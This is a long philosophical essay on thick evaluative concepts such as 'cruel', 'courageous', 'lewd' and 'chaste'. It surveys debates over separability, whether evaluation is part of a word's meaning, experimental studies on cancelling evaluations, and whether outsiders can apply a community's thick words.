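There is little other evidence that evaluative words are shapeless, meaning that no descriptive pattern lies behind them. McDowell claimed only to be removing the prejudice that there must be such a pattern. He pointed out that this does not follow from the view, which most philosophers accept, that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some descriptive respect. Kirchin, who broadly agrees with McDowell about thick concepts, adds that "kind" could be shapeless only if there were infinitely many ways of being kind, because any finite number, even 20,005, could be listed. He concludes only that evaluative words could be shapeless, and Väyrynen replies that they could equally well not be.

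Väyrynen also doubts that shapelessness has anything to do with evaluation. The creatures that feel pain or hold beliefs may have nothing in common that we could describe without psychological words, but philosophers of mind draw no dramatic conclusion from this. If many non-evaluative words are shapeless too, we can infer little about values from the shapelessness of "cruel".

Context may also explain why paraphrases fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Väyrynen's later work, notes that how offensive a remark must be to count as rude may vary with the occasion, and that being generous with money differs from being generous with time. A fixed neutral paraphrase will not match a word whose standard varies. The standard for "tall" also varies, since a tall jockey may be shorter than a short basketball player, yet nobody thinks that "tall" contains a hidden evaluation. This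 explanation fits "rude" well but the chocolate example less well, because there the facts about the child change and the standard for kindness apparently does not. Väyrynen needs the more general point to explain that case.

The shapelessness of evaluative words would not show that thick concepts are inseparable. Good acts are at least as varied as kind ones, so if "kind" is shapeless, "good" presumably is too, and a concept with "good" as a part would inherit that shapelessness. Kirchin concedes this, and Elstein and Hurka make the same point about McDowell's related claim that nobody can codify moral judgements in general principles. A defender of separability should therefore expect thick concepts to resist neutral description if thin ones do.

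### What separability does not require

McDowell's argument counts against the assumption that every thick word has a neutral description that someone could grasp independently and that picks out exactly the same things. The two-component analysis makes this assumption, but separability doesn't require it, because a concept can have two parts without either part alone determining what the concept applies to. For example, anyone who knows what chairs are can grasp part of the phrase "favourite chair", but nobody can pick out someone's favourite chair without also knowing what that person likes.

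Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher who defends inseparability, has objected to this solution as it appears in Allan Gibbard's analysis of "lewd". Gibbard held that the word condemns acts that go beyond certain limits on sexual display, without specifying the limits. It has some descriptive meaning, but not enough to determine which acts it applies to. Dancy replied that he could not understand "not enough", because any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term. Elstein and Hurka seem right to answer that it would be the whole meaning of a different term. The description in "favourite chair" is the whole meaning of "chair", but that does not make every chair a favourite.

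Blackburn has come to a similar view. In a 2013 passage that Kirchin quotes, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody still thought that a purely descriptive concept gives the extension of "cruel" or "courageous". His example was "pig-headed", which describes someone as firm in the face of argument and criticises that firmness as undue. We cannot tell who is pig-headed without judging when firmness becomes undue, but he thought it obvious that the word has two dimensions. On this view, McDowell is right that the outsider will fail, simply because the outsider has only one of the two parts.

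### Analyses that let evaluation fix the extension

If the evaluation helps to decide what counts as cruel or courageous, a defender of separability has to say how. In an early proposal from 1992, Stephan Burton suggested that a thick word means "x is E in virtue of some particular instance of D", where E is an evaluation and D a description. On this view, to call an act selfish is to call it bad, in a certain way, in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself before others. Not every instance of putting oneself before others is selfish. I may not be selfish if I help myself when I could have given the same benefit to each of two other people, but I might be if there were seven of them. The word's meaning does not include the details that make the difference, so an outsider who grasped only "putting oneself before others" would not know when to call an act selfish.

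The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is difficult to say what decides which instances count. If we have to consult our sense of what is selfish, the analysis is circular. Elstein and Hurka also dislike Burton's denial that the bad instances must share some narrower property that the other instances lack. They want to keep the traditional principle that if certain properties make one act wrong, any other act with those properties is wrong too.

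Their own first proposal deals with words whose descriptions are incomplete. Slightly simplified, their analysis of "distributively just" is:

> x is good, and x has some unspecified properties X, Y and Z that belong to it as a distribution and make any distribution that has them good.

The description rules out some uses of "just". Nobody can call a gift to a stranger distributively just on the grounds that it was generous, since generosity is not a property of distributions. But the description leaves open whether a just distribution is an equal one or one that rewards merit, because that depends on which properties make distributions good. The analysis therefore explains how an egalitarian and a believer in merit can disagree about justice. On the two-component analysis, by contrast, each would attach approval to a different description, so they would express different concepts by "just".

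Virtue words need something more. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae to hold off the Persians were courageous, whereas someone who refuses a robber's demand for "A nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Both accept a grave risk, but only the Spartans had something worth dying for. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "courageous", again slightly simplified, is:

> x is good; a person who does x accepts harm, or a risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh it; and any act with this feature is good because of it.

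"Good" appears here in two roles. The global evaluation applies to the act and to everything else that "courageous" covers. The embedded evaluation applies to something within the description, in this case the person's goal. The Spartans hoped to preserve Greek civilisation, which was also worth preserving in peacetime, when doing so took no courage. So we can judge the goal without knowing what courage is, which keeps the analysis from being circular.

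It also clearly explains the sailor's quarrel with his friends. They agree about the gales and the odds of a capsize. A solo winter crossing may be brave if it is worth that risk, but otherwise it is foolhardy, which is close to what his friends mean by "reckless". So they disagree about how much the crossing is worth, and they could do so without using the words "brave" or "reckless".

The analysis may be too strict. Many people would call a soldier brave for risking his life in an unjust cause. Elstein and Hurka say the everyday concept leaves open whether the goal must really be good or whether the person need only believe, through no fault of their own, that it is. But a thief who climbs a sheer wall to steal a painting may know that his goal is bad, and some people would still call the climb brave. Since the analyses are only sketches, a case like this counts more against their details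 than against the strategy.

Brent Kyle proposed a different approach, the Expansion View, in 2020. When someone says "Chuck is ready", the context tells us whether he is ready to party or ready for work. Kyle thinks that thick concepts are thin ones that we have filled out in a similar way. "Kind" is roughly "good to someone as an end", and "courageous" is roughly "true to a good cause despite risk". Burton, Elstein and Hurka all include a clause saying that the description explains the evaluation, but Kyle sees no need for it. His view also doesn't imply that an outsider could find a matching neutral description.

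But many reckless acts also fit Kyle's rough analysis of courage. A man who swims out alone through heavy surf to save a drowning dog is true to a good cause despite risk, but he may well be reckless. Kyle could add that the risk must not be too great. If "too great" means only "greater than a courageous person would accept", the analysis is circular. He could avoid this by comparing the risk with the good at stake, as Elstein and Hurka do, but his analysis would then look much more like theirs.

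### Applying the analysis to "cruel"

Elstein and Hurka discuss cruelty in order to answer Putnam's counterexamples to "causing deep suffering". The surgeons who operated before anaesthetics are easy to exclude, because cruelty depends on motive. A cruel person either wants the pain for its own sake or is indifferent to it. (If motives did not matter, they remark, a falling rock could be cruel.) To include the person who ruins a young talent without causing obvious pain, they replace "pain" with "evil", a thin word that also covers the loss of a great good. Putting these changes into the form they use for courage gives:

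On one analysis, "x is cruel" means that three conditions hold. First, x is bad. Second, a person who does x causes someone an evil, either wanting it for its own sake or being indifferent to it. Third, any act of which the second condition is true is bad for that reason.

This gives sensible answers about the daughter's letter in the clearest cases. If she dreads hurting her father and writes only because she cannot go on seeing him, the letter is not cruel, however much it hurts. If she chose the sentences that would hurt him most because she wanted him to suffer, the letter is cruel.

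But suppose a man locks his small son in a dark cellar to toughen him up, and hates to hear him cry. He doesn't want the boy's misery for its own sake, and he isn't indifferent to it, but most people would call what he does cruel. A defender of separability can handle this case by replacing "being indifferent to it" with "caring about it less than its badness warrants". Elstein and Hurka already treat selfishness and cowardice this way, as failures to care about things in proportion to their value. The daughter's case then becomes harder, as it probably should. She cares about her father's pain, so we have to ask whether she cares enough, given how ill he is and why she is breaking with him.

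The repaired analysis contains no thick words, so if Putnam thought that the failure of "causing deep suffering" ruled out an analysis of this kind, he concluded this too quickly. But to apply it, we have to judge what counts as an evil, how bad it is and how much concern it calls for, and nobody could decide whether the letter is cruel without making these judgements. Putnam's claim that we need an evaluative point of view to use the word with discrimination therefore still stands, even if the parts of the concept can be separated.

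### The case for inseparability

A defender of inseparability could accept an analysis like this one and still deny that the "good" and "bad" in it are independent of the thick concept. Perhaps we can tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters to courage only by relying on judgements we have already made about courage. Elstein and Hurka find this hard to believe, because it would mean we could know a goal is worth dying for without yet knowing whether it is worth sticking to, which is what matters to integrity. Surely, they say, if the Spartans were brave to fight for Greece, they would also have shown integrity by refusing money to abandon it. If each virtue had its own kind of goodness, that connection would look like a coincidence.

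Kirchin suggested a better reply to Elstein and Hurka. Even after we have made all the thin judgements, we may need further evaluation to reach the thick concept. In the daughter's case, two people might agree about how bad her father's pain is and how much she minds it, and still disagree about whether her lack of concern amounts to cruelty or only to coldness. An inseparabilist will say we learn to draw this line from examples of cruelty and not from a general understanding of "bad". Elstein and Hurka answer that their descriptions are incomplete, which leaves room for further thin judgements, and they ask what judgement is still missing. That is a fair question, but they have not finished an analysis of any virtue or vice word, so they cannot show that nothing is missing either.

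The positive view takes several forms. Dancy thinks that even talk of combining evaluation with description is misleading, because it suggests there were two things to combine. According to Kirchin, Debbie Roberts separates what a concept means from the features that make it apply. Giving up a seat on a bus may be kind, but bus seats are not part of what "kind" means, and she suggests that the concept may contain no non-evaluative description. Kirchin himself thinks that thick concepts are just as evaluative as thin ones, only more specific. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that all evaluation comes down to being for or against something.

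Kirchin supports this with words whose evaluation changes direction. Elegance may be a strength in one poem and a weakness in another that needs to sound raw, so "elegant" cannot simply mean "good" plus a description. A defender of separability can let the attitude vary, but Kirchin thinks that the more freely both the attitude and the description vary, the harder it is to explain why two people who argue about whether a poem is elegant are using the same concept. This is a real difficulty for "elegant", but it matters less for "cruel", which people nearly always use to condemn.

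Inseparabilists in turn have to explain how one meaning can be both descriptive and evaluative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a meaning cannot be both wholly evaluative and wholly non-evaluative. To explain the descriptive side, inseparabilists can point to implications that a competent speaker must grasp, for example that a selfish act gives some priority to oneself. They cannot count every implication as part of the meaning, because "x is a horse" implies that x is not a wombat, and wombats have nothing to do with what "horse" means.

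The evaluative side is harder to explain. Dancy suggests that thick concepts, like thin ones, have practical relevance of their own. Water matters to what I should do only because of something else, such as my thirst, but if an act's being courageous matters, no further explanation is needed. Some philosophers, however, hold that a consideration gives a person a reason to act only if it connects with that person's motives, and on their view courage needs further explanation just as water does. Dancy's suggestion also fits objectionable concepts badly. People who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" will not agree that chastity matters in itself, and it is then unclear why courage should matter in itself.

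Kirchin thinks a thick concept has only one ingredient, so he does not have to explain how two are joined. But if evaluation need not be for or against anything, it is hard to say which concepts are evaluative, and he accepts a large grey area that may include even "similar" and "relevant". He admits that he has no conclusive argument for his view, only an account that he thinks makes better sense of how people evaluate things.

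Separability currently has the clearer explanation, and the main evidence against it is that nobody has produced a complete analysis of a word like "cruel". That evidence is not very strong, because a concept can have parts even if no language has the words to state them exactly.

### Does criticising "cute" require separation?

Blackburn argues on moral grounds that description and evaluation can be separated. He thinks people who call adult women cute are responding to a childlike, unthreatening appearance or to signs of willingness to be subservient, the men with admiration or desire and the women with envy and emulation. He thinks this is a bad way to respond, and that to criticise it we must separate what these people notice from how they react to it. If we say only that they perceive cuteness and respond as it deserves, he argues, we can't explain where they go wrong.

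Inseparabilists can answer this objection because they can still describe what "cute" applies to. They can accept that calling a woman cute implies something about a childlike and unthreatening appearance, as long as they deny that such descriptions capture all of the word's descriptive content. They can then say, as Blackburn does, that no such feature makes it appropriate to admire an adult. Kirchin adds that they can use other evaluative terms to criticise the word's use, for example by calling that use unkind or pointing out the hurt it causes.

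He also doubts that separation gives the critic much help. Suppose both sides agree on a neutral description of how a woman dresses and speaks, but only one side admires it. The critic still has to show that the admiration is a mistake, and the neutral description will not do that. Blackburn is right that criticism is easier when we can say what people are reacting to. But we can often say this well enough without a complete analysis of the word, just as someone can explain what is wrong with a joke without being able to define "funny".

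### If each side is right

If thick concepts are separable, the sailor's friends could in principle say everything they mean by "reckless" by stating the odds and then saying that the crossing is not worth the risk. An assistant could check the odds and label the rest as evaluation. But checking the odds alone would not settle whether the crossing was reckless, because on any analysis that survives McDowell's argument, that also depends on what the crossing is worth.

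Separating the description from the evaluation would not restore the dichotomy that Putnam attacked either. Elstein and Hurka wrote their analyses so that both cognitivists and non-cognitivists could use them. If "good" and "bad" can state facts, "cruel" can too, and the evaluative part of the friends' claim may be as open to reason as the part about the weather. Whether it is depends on thin concepts like "good" and "bad".

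If thick concepts are inseparable, the daughter and a friend might agree on every neutral description of the letter and on how good or bad everything in it is, and still disagree about whether it is cruel. "Cruel" would then have no purely factual part for the assistant to correct, though the assistant could still correct the daughter if she had misunderstood her father's illness. It also would not follow that one of them must be right about the letter. Kirchin warns that an argument about our concepts does not by itself establish that features such as cruelty are real.

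Unlike separability, inseparability also requires the evaluation to be part of what "cruel" means. If people merely tend to condemn what they call cruel, as they tend to dread what they call a gale, the word has no evaluative meaning that could be inseparable from the description.

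## Is the evaluation part of what a thick word means, or only of how it is used?

People who call a letter cruel are nearly always criticising it, but the criticism may not be part of what "cruel" means. People often convey things that their words do not mean. A host who says "It's getting late", for example, may be hinting that the guests should leave. If "cruel" conveys condemnation in a similar way, its meaning might be wholly descriptive, and the daughter could admit that her letter is cruel without admitting that anything is wrong with it. Whether Philippa Foot succeeded in deriving a condemnation from a description also depends on whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning.

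### From "rude" to "lewd"

With both of its steps spelled out, Foot's argument is:

1. The remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect.
2. So the remark is rude.
3. So the remark is bad in a certain way.

If both steps follow from the meanings of the words, a description can entail an evaluation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with an argument of the same form: a dance is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a certain way. Many people who see nothing wrong with overt sexual display accept the premise and reject the conclusion, and they do not seem to contradict themselves. For them "lewd" expresses an objectionable concept, a thick concept whose customary evaluation they reject. Atheists may feel the same about "blasphemous", and someone who believes in unrestrained markets might even object to "selfish".

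Hare had made this reply with an ethnic slur, and slurs may be a special case. The reply is stronger with "lewd", which is a more ordinary evaluative word. If the argument about the dance is bad, Foot's argument may well be bad for the same reason.

It is harder to say which step fails. People who object to "lewd" tend to avoid the word, which might suggest that an overt sexual display need not be lewd. But Foot's point about prunes applies here too, since refusing to call the dance lewd does not show that it isn't. This defends only the step from the description to the thick word. If the dance is lewd whether or not we like the word, and there is nothing bad about it, then "lewd" does not imply "bad".

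Foot needs a word for which both steps hold. "Rude" may be such a word. The reply does not rule this out, because it gives no example of a remark that meets her description without being rude. However, the more firmly we treat badness as part of what "rude" means, the easier it is to doubt that giving offence through disrespect is always rude.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Hare could also retreat to a weaker claim. Perhaps "rude" expresses the same proposition as some neutral phrase, and only the choice of word conveys condemnation. There would then still be a gap between descriptive and evaluative concepts, even if the word "rude" bridges it. Hare conceded that English rarely has such a neutral phrase, but he thought that scare quotes or a certain tone of voice could make the word itself neutral.

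### The semantic view

Most philosophers hold the semantic view, on which a sentence with a thick word literally expresses an evaluation. The main evidence is that denying the evaluation sounds contradictory, as in "Mocking him was cruel, and not bad in any way." On the semantic view, this sounds contradictory because the second half of the sentence denies part of what the first half asserts. Non-cognitivists can similarly say that the speaker expresses disapproval and then disowns it.

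Some thick words seem to express praise in some contexts and criticism in others. Blackburn pointed out that "frugal" is usually praise but becomes a criticism of someone whose main job is to entertain guests. Hare imagined a person who found an act fun because it was cruel. Neither example refutes the view that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning, because a speaker can use a word to convey something other than its usual meaning, and some defenders of the view let the meaning vary with the context.

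The view that evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning faces a more serious problem with objectionable concepts. If "chaste" partly means that a certain kind of sexual restraint is good, and such restraint is not good, then nobody has ever been chaste. People who reject the ideal of chastity would have to say that a nun who has kept her vows for fifty years is not chaste. Matti Eklund has argued that we should not treat objectionable words as applying to nothing.

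### Negation and suspension

Eklund also considered how thick words behave inside longer sentences. Someone who says "Isolde isn't tall" has not called her tall. If "chaste" contained praise the way "tall" contains a claim about height, we would expect the praise to disappear from "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" and "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan". But people who object to the word are reluctant to say any of these things. The evaluation survives the negation, the question and the "if", which linguists call projection.

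Felka and Franzén, in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, think the semantic view can explain this. They build on a suggestion by Brent Kyle and rely on the expectation that people will be as informative as they can. Someone who thinks that sexual display is never bad could say that nobody is lewd. If she says only that Mick isn't lewd, her listeners will infer that she thinks other people are. She can therefore object to what the sentence suggests, even if its literal meaning does not evaluate anyone. This seems plausible, and it means that projection alone does not refute the semantic view.

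But speakers can also suspend the evaluation, as long as they do so indirectly. Someone who has no opinion about chastity could say "Whether or not it's a good thing, we can truthfully and neutrally describe Isolde as chaste," and many people find this sentence acceptable. In an example of Eklund's, a visitor enjoys a carnival but complains that it wasn't lewd, and hopes that next year's will be. She does not seem to be hoping for something bad.

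It is hard to see how she could say this if "lewd" literally condemned what it describes. A defender of the semantic view can answer that she is speaking playfully, or that "neutrally" in the sentence about Isolde signals a special use of "chaste". These answers are possible, but they complicate the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people's intuitions about such sentences may be neither firm nor widely shared.

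The evaluation in a slur is much harder to suspend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* notes that it sounds notably worse to say that Hans is truthfully and neutrally a Kraut, whether or not that is a bad thing. A speaker who merely reports someone else's slur also tends to seem contemptuous, whereas we can report that Pam called a show lewd without seeming to condemn it ourselves. So Hare's comparison of thick words to slurs was probably too hasty, although the argument from "lewd" does not need it.

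### How else could a word convey an evaluation?

Opponents of the semantic view think that thick words convey their evaluations less directly, and one candidate is presupposition. Someone who says "He has stopped smoking" or "He hasn't stopped smoking" takes for granted that he used to smoke. Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic think that, similarly, someone who says "Sarah is generous" asserts that she gives without expecting anything back, and takes for granted that giving in this way is good. This explains why the evaluation survives negation, and why denying it outright sounds so bad, as "He has stopped smoking, and he never smoked" does.

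Felka and Franzén object that speakers can normally put a presupposition into an "if" clause. "If he used to smoke, he has stopped" is fine, but "If overt sexual display is bad in some way, then Mick is lewd" is strange. Cepollaro and Stojanovic had replied that some presuppositions also sound strange in an "if" clause. "She" presupposes that the person is female, yet "If John is female, she is popular" sounds wrong. Felka and Franzén answer that the name "John" makes this sentence sound wrong, because a similar sentence about someone called Carmen is acceptable.

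Another worry is that we usually avoid presupposing something we expect our listeners to reject, but it can still make sense to call someone chaste in front of people known to dislike the idea of chastity.

Conventional implicature is another candidate. "The boat is small but sturdy" suggests that small boats are not usually sturdy. The suggestion comes from the meaning of "but", yet the sentence would still be true if small boats were always sturdy. A speaker can remove the suggestion by replacing "but" with "and". Thick words rarely have such a neutral replacement, and it is unclear what could replace "rude" or "heroic". The contrast that "but" conveys is also very hard to suspend. "Whether or not its sturdiness is surprising, the boat is small but sturdy" sounds wrong in a way the sentence about Isolde does not.

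Blackburn has sometimes suggested that the evaluation is a conversational implicature, which listeners infer from the speaker's choice to say this rather than something else. If I ask you to dinner and you answer "I have an early train", I will conclude that you aren't coming, but you can add "I'll come anyway" without contradicting yourself. If the evaluation worked the same way, it should be just as easy to say "Taking the last piece of cake is selfish, but I don't mean that it's bad", and most people find that odd. Conversational implicatures also tend to vanish under negation. For example, "I don't have an early train" does not suggest that you aren't coming.

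Väyrynen's own proposal fits the data more closely. When someone says "The show was lewd", the main point is normally that the show was of a certain kind, and the speaker takes it for granted that such shows are bad. A listener who replies "No, it was quite tame" disputes the main point. To dispute the evaluation, she has to change the subject, perhaps by asking what is wrong with a bit of sex on stage.

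On this view, the evaluation comes from the common knowledge that people who call something lewd usually disapprove of it. The evaluation survives negation, as background information generally does. Flatly denying it sounds odd because listeners expect it by default, but a speaker can set it aside by making her own attitude clear.

Grice's Razor also supports a view of this kind. According to this principle, we should not add something to a word's meaning if general facts about conversation already explain what people convey with it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty. Someone who rejects morality altogether might be as reluctant to say "That wasn't wrong" as to say "That was wrong." If projection shows that the evaluation in "lewd" is not part of its meaning, it may show the same about "wrong", and few philosophers would accept that.

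### What ordinary speakers say

Until recently, philosophers relied on their own intuitions about such sentences. For *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) instead recruited 868 English speakers online and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training in what counts as a contradiction. In each sentence, an invented speaker called Sally said something and then took part of it back. For example, she called Amy rude but added that she was "not saying something negative" about her. Participants rated whether Sally had contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). Each participant saw sentences from only one of seven groups.

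| What Sally took back | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Something her words entail | It's a couch, but she isn't saying it's furniture | 7.33 |
| Evaluation of behaviour, negative word | "rude" | 7.29 |
| Evaluation of character, negative word | "rude" | 7.21 |
| Evaluation of character, positive word | "friendly" | 6.22 |
| Evaluation of behaviour, positive word | "friendly" | 5.98 |
| An implicature common to most contexts | Zoe ate some of the cookies, but Sally isn't saying she left any | 3.04 |
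| An implicature that depends on the context | The chocolate is good value, but she isn't saying they should buy it | 2.70 |

The ratings for negative words did not differ significantly from those for entailments, while the ratings for positive words were clearly lower. Both were far above the ratings for conversational implicatures. The daughter says her letter is "honest, not cruel". Of the twelve thick words in the study, "honest" had the lowest ratings and "cruel" the highest. For behaviour, "honest" scored 5.12 and "cruel" 8.05.

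This is good evidence against the view that thick words only conversationally implicate their evaluations. Willemsen and Reuter think it favours the semantic view, but they admit that it does not rule out presupposition or conventional implicature, which are also hard to cancel. They count Väyrynen among those who believe in conversational implicature, but in his encyclopedia entry he denies that the evaluation is an implicature, because speakers cannot cancel it directly. His view therefore also predicts high ratings.

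This experiment did not use indirect sentences like the one about Isolde, which are needed to separate his view from the semantic one. It also left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, which provide the best examples of suspension.

In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Cepollaro commented on Willemsen's summary of this research and was cautious about how much such results can settle. Either theory can accept part of the result and explain away the rest. A semantic theorist can say that people sometimes make sense of a contradictory sentence by reading the thick word non-literally. A pragmatic theorist can say that the evaluation is cancellable but so habitual that people struggle to ignore it.

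### Are positive words different?

No theory of thick concepts had predicted the gap between positive and negative words. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, then found the same gap between thin words such as "good" and "bad". If any word evaluates because of its meaning, "good" does, so one word's evaluation can be easier to cancel than another's for reasons unrelated to whether it is part of the word's meaning. The low score for "honest" is therefore weak evidence that "honest" is a descriptive word.

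Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, tried to explain the gap. They gave 700 people one sentence each. In it, the speaker called someone's action courageous, for example, but denied saying anything positive or negative about it and added, "I mean this in a fully neutral way." The denial rules out criticism as well as praise because a speaker who calls someone honest without praising them might mean that they are too honest.

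Negative thick words still received contradiction ratings well above the midpoint of the nine-point scale. Positive ones averaged 4.90, but few participants chose a number near the middle. The most common answers were 1, meaning no contradiction at all, and 9, meaning a blatant one.

The researchers concluded that positive words have two uses. We can call someone honest to praise them, or to report that they did what we expect of any decent person. In a second study, 340 participants rated negative behaviour as further than positive behaviour from what they expect of others. The third study varied whether someone met or exceeded an expectation, and participants took a positive word to express little or no praise when the person had only met it.

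These findings make it plausible that "honest" often conveys no praise. But someone who reports that a person has met a standard of decency has arguably still evaluated them, just as a teacher evaluates an essay by giving it a pass. So the studies may not have found a use of "honest" that is free of evaluation.

The gap between positive and negative thick words may also be less general than it seemed. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) used the cancellation test and other tasks to study thick words in English, Dutch and Italian, and found no reliable difference between positive and negative ones. It also compared moral words with words for judging beliefs and works of art, and found no reliable difference between these groups.

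The 2026 study mainly tested whether thick words are special at all, or whether they behave as they do only because they have pleasant or unpleasant associations. An earlier paper, *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022), had found that these associations, and the words that appear near a word in large collections of text, predict how easily people can cancel its evaluation. But when the 2026 study compared thick words with descriptive words that are equally pleasant or unpleasant, the two groups still behaved differently. This counts against reducing the evaluation to good or bad feeling, but it leaves open whether the difference comes from the meaning of thick words or from a settled habit of using them to approve and disapprove.

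### Thick words in ordinary text

Other evidence comes from what people write outside experiments. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, counted how often each of 45 adjectives followed "truly" or "really" in a large collection of American English. They expected these modifiers to appear more often with evaluative words, since "truly honest" sounds more natural than "truly sunny", though both adjectives have pleasant associations.

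They were largely right. "Truly" came before "courageous" 2.74 times in every thousand uses, and never before "tall". After removing two words with unusually high scores, they fitted a model that correctly classified 90.7 per cent of the rest as evaluative or not. "Very" did not show the same pattern, so people were not just intensifying whatever they could. However, one of the model's four mistakes was to classify "cruel" as non-evaluative.

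This method can pick out words that people regularly use to evaluate. But defenders of the semantic view and of its rivals all agree that people regularly use thick words this way, so the counts do not support one view over another. For the same reason, the mistake about "cruel" does not show that its meaning is neutral.

### Bad, but not to be avoided?

Foot's argument concludes that something is bad in a certain way, which does not yet amount to an "ought". Willemsen reports an experiment with Judith Martens that tested whether people find it contradictory to use a thick word while withholding the "ought". In one example, Sally says that what Jim did was cruel, but that she is not saying he should have acted differently. The contradiction ratings for every thick word were below the midpoint, and lower even than those for conversational implicatures.

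In another study by Willemsen and Martens, people took thick words to count strongly for or against an option when someone was deciding what to do. The two results are compatible, because a consideration can weigh against an act without settling the matter. The daughter could admit that her letter is cruel and still think she should send it. So even if Foot's argument works for "rude", it shows only that the remark was bad in a way, not that the speaker ought not to have made it.

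### If the evaluation comes from use

If Väyrynen is right, a speaker can use a thick word without evaluating what it describes. An atheist can call a film blasphemous and mean only that it treats sacred things with contempt, although she may have to make this clear, because her listeners will expect her to disapprove. The step from "rude" to "bad" in Foot's argument would then fail. Thick words would no longer threaten the distinction between descriptive and evaluative concepts, because "blasphemous" would express a descriptive concept that most people happen to use to condemn things.

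The result is similar if the evaluation is attached to the word by convention but isn't part of what the sentence literally says, like the contrast conveyed by "but". A person could not use the word "rude" without committing herself to the evaluation, but she could still have the neutral thought, and perhaps an assistant could help her find words for it.

If the semantic view is right, thick concepts would still threaten the fact–value distinction. But that would not be enough to vindicate Foot, who also needs a neutral description that guarantees that behaviour is rude. At present the semantic view seems more plausible for "cruel" than for "chaste" or "lewd", and the same answer may not hold for every thick word.

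The arguments in this debate concern only what Elstein and Hurka call the global evaluation, the overall verdict a thick word conveys. Even if that verdict were not part of the meaning, some thick words would still not be purely descriptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Väyrynen's view allows embedded evaluations, such as the evaluation of the goal in "courageous", to remain part of the meaning.

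"Reckless" probably works like this. The sailor's friends might be fond of recklessness and call the crossing reckless without condemning it, but they would still have to judge what the crossing is worth.

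## Can someone who does not share an outlook apply its thick words correctly?

A woman who rather admires recklessness could probably still tell which voyages the sailor's friends would call reckless, if she knew the friends well enough to know what frightens them and what they think is worth a risk. She would find it much harder with only a logbook that described past voyages in neutral words and recorded the friends' verdict on each. McDowell's premise that no outsider could master a thick word is about someone who has only the logbook, while Hare's best-known reply to it is about someone more like the woman who knows the friends.

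### Sharing, understanding and predicting

An evaluative outlook is the set of concerns and standards that gives a thick concept its point. People who share the outlook behind a word care about what the word picks out. Others understand the outlook imaginatively, as a historian may understand duelling and see what "honour" was for without caring about it personally. Someone could also try to predict how people who share the outlook would apply the word, by looking for non-evaluative similarities among past cases without asking why anybody cares about them.

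McDowell, Williams and Putnam all think that a person can apply a thick word without sharing the outlook behind it, but must try to understand that outlook. In a passage that Blomberg quotes, Williams says that an "insightful observer" can anticipate how people will use a concept without sharing their values, but must "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point".

Putnam also claimed, in a passage the Mises Review quotes, that nobody can say what the descriptive meaning of "cruel" is without using that word or a synonym. But people can often apply a word without being able to state a rule for it. Most English speakers could not say when to use "the", but they rarely get it wrong. So even if Putnam is right, an outsider might still learn to predict who will call what cruel.

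Blomberg complains that nobody has explained what it is to grasp an evaluative point imaginatively without accepting it. Kirchin offers an explanation with the example of an anthropologist who studies two groups. One has a concept just like our "taboo" but applies it to different foods, games and sexual orientations. The other has a concept, which Kirchin calls "schmaboo", that applies only to the activities of physically disabled people and never after dark. Activities that are schmaboo are punishable by death. The anthropologist would never adopt "schmaboo", but she can use her own ideas of blame, limits and what is beyond the pale to imagine how the group sees things. On this account, she needs some evaluative interests of her own, but she need not share the group's.

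This is a believable account of how anthropologists work, but it does not show that they must work this way. Kirchin thinks it highly doubtful that anyone could understand another society with only concepts like "chair", "table" and "left", plus a bare notion of being for or against things. Hare thought that someone could at least predict what its members would say. He imagined a "hard-bitten" man who can recognise the qualities that other people call kind, though he does not esteem them himself. When the man meets somebody whose qualities differ only slightly from these, he can predict that other people will call that person kind too. Hare says the man does not have to admire the person himself, but only has to be confident that others will.

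Blomberg answers that Hare assumes the point in dispute, that the qualities people call kind are neutral. Hare also seems to be arguing against a view McDowell had disowned, that one must share an outlook to apply its words correctly. And Hare's hard-bitten man knows a good deal about what other people esteem. If he knows that his neighbours admire gifts that involve some sacrifice and despise gifts meant to impress, he has already begun to make sense of their admiration, even if he cares little about it. That makes him Williams's observer, and McDowell can agree that he will apply the word correctly.

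This defence makes the premise more plausible but weaker. One can state the fact that the neighbours despise showy gifts without despising anything. An outsider who could use such facts might predict every use of "kind" without evaluating anything. McDowell's premise is then only that neutral facts about the acts are not enough, and that one also needs to know how people evaluate them. To predict when the sailor's friends will say "reckless", for example, one has to know how much they think a winter crossing is worth, which no information about the sea would reveal.

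Blomberg thinks the two sides have reached a stand-off between intuitions, but that Hare has more to prove, because he needs every thick concept to be one that outsiders can apply correctly, whereas McDowell needs only one that they cannot.

### The hypertraditional society

Even an observer who predicts a community's judgements perfectly may be unable to make those judgements herself. Williams explored this gap by imagining a "hypertraditional" society, which is as homogeneous as possible and hardly reflects on its own practices. Its members make ethical judgements only with thick concepts. Suppose they have a word for the disgrace of eating before one's elders have eaten. They apply it carefully, and withdraw it if they learn that the elders had already eaten. Williams thought that such judgements could be true and amount to knowledge.

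Suppose a member of the society then asks whether this is a good way to live. Williams thought that this question requires thin concepts, which the society had managed without. He also thought that such reflection "characteristically disturbs, unseats, or replaces" traditional concepts. People who lose a concept can no longer make judgements with it, so they lose the knowledge those judgements expressed. He concluded that, in ethics, "reflection can destroy knowledge". His real-life example was chastity, a concept that he thought modern societies had given up or drifted away from over the past two centuries or less.

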